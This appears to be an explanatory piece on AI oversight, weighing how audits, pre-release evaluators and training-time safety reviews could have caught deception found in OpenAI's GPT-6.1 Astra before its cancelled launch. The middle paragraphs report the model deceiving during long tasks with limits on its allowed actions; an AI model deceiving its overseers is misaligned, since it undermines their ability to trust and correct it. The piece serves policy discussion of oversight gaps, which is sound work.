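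A state audit could have established that no federal law required OpenAI to run these tests or act on them, but it would not have found the problem. A yearly audit of the company might have reported months later that a bad test result had stopped a launch. Because the company gave up a major release, that report would have been good evidence about its procedures, but it would have come too late to affect the decision. Inspectors counting chips at a data centre would have seen an ordinary training run.

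Outside evaluators testing the model before release could have caught the problem in time if their tests had included long tasks with clear limits on what the model was allowed to do. They would also have needed to receive the model early enough. Evaluators due to start a week before an October launch would never have seen it, because OpenAI cancelled the launch in September.

A check during training could have come even earlier. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An outside reviewer of those documents might have learned about the deception while the company could still change the training. But the reviewer would need frequent access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

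Outside checks may still be needed even though OpenAI's own tests found the problem. Outsiders know about the test results only because the company chose to disclose them. If another developer got similar results and released its model anyway, outsiders might not notice anything unusual about the launch.

A company's staff can still use a model after its launch is cancelled. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. To confirm that, an auditor would need the right to ask what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra after 28 September, which a check tied to public release would not give.
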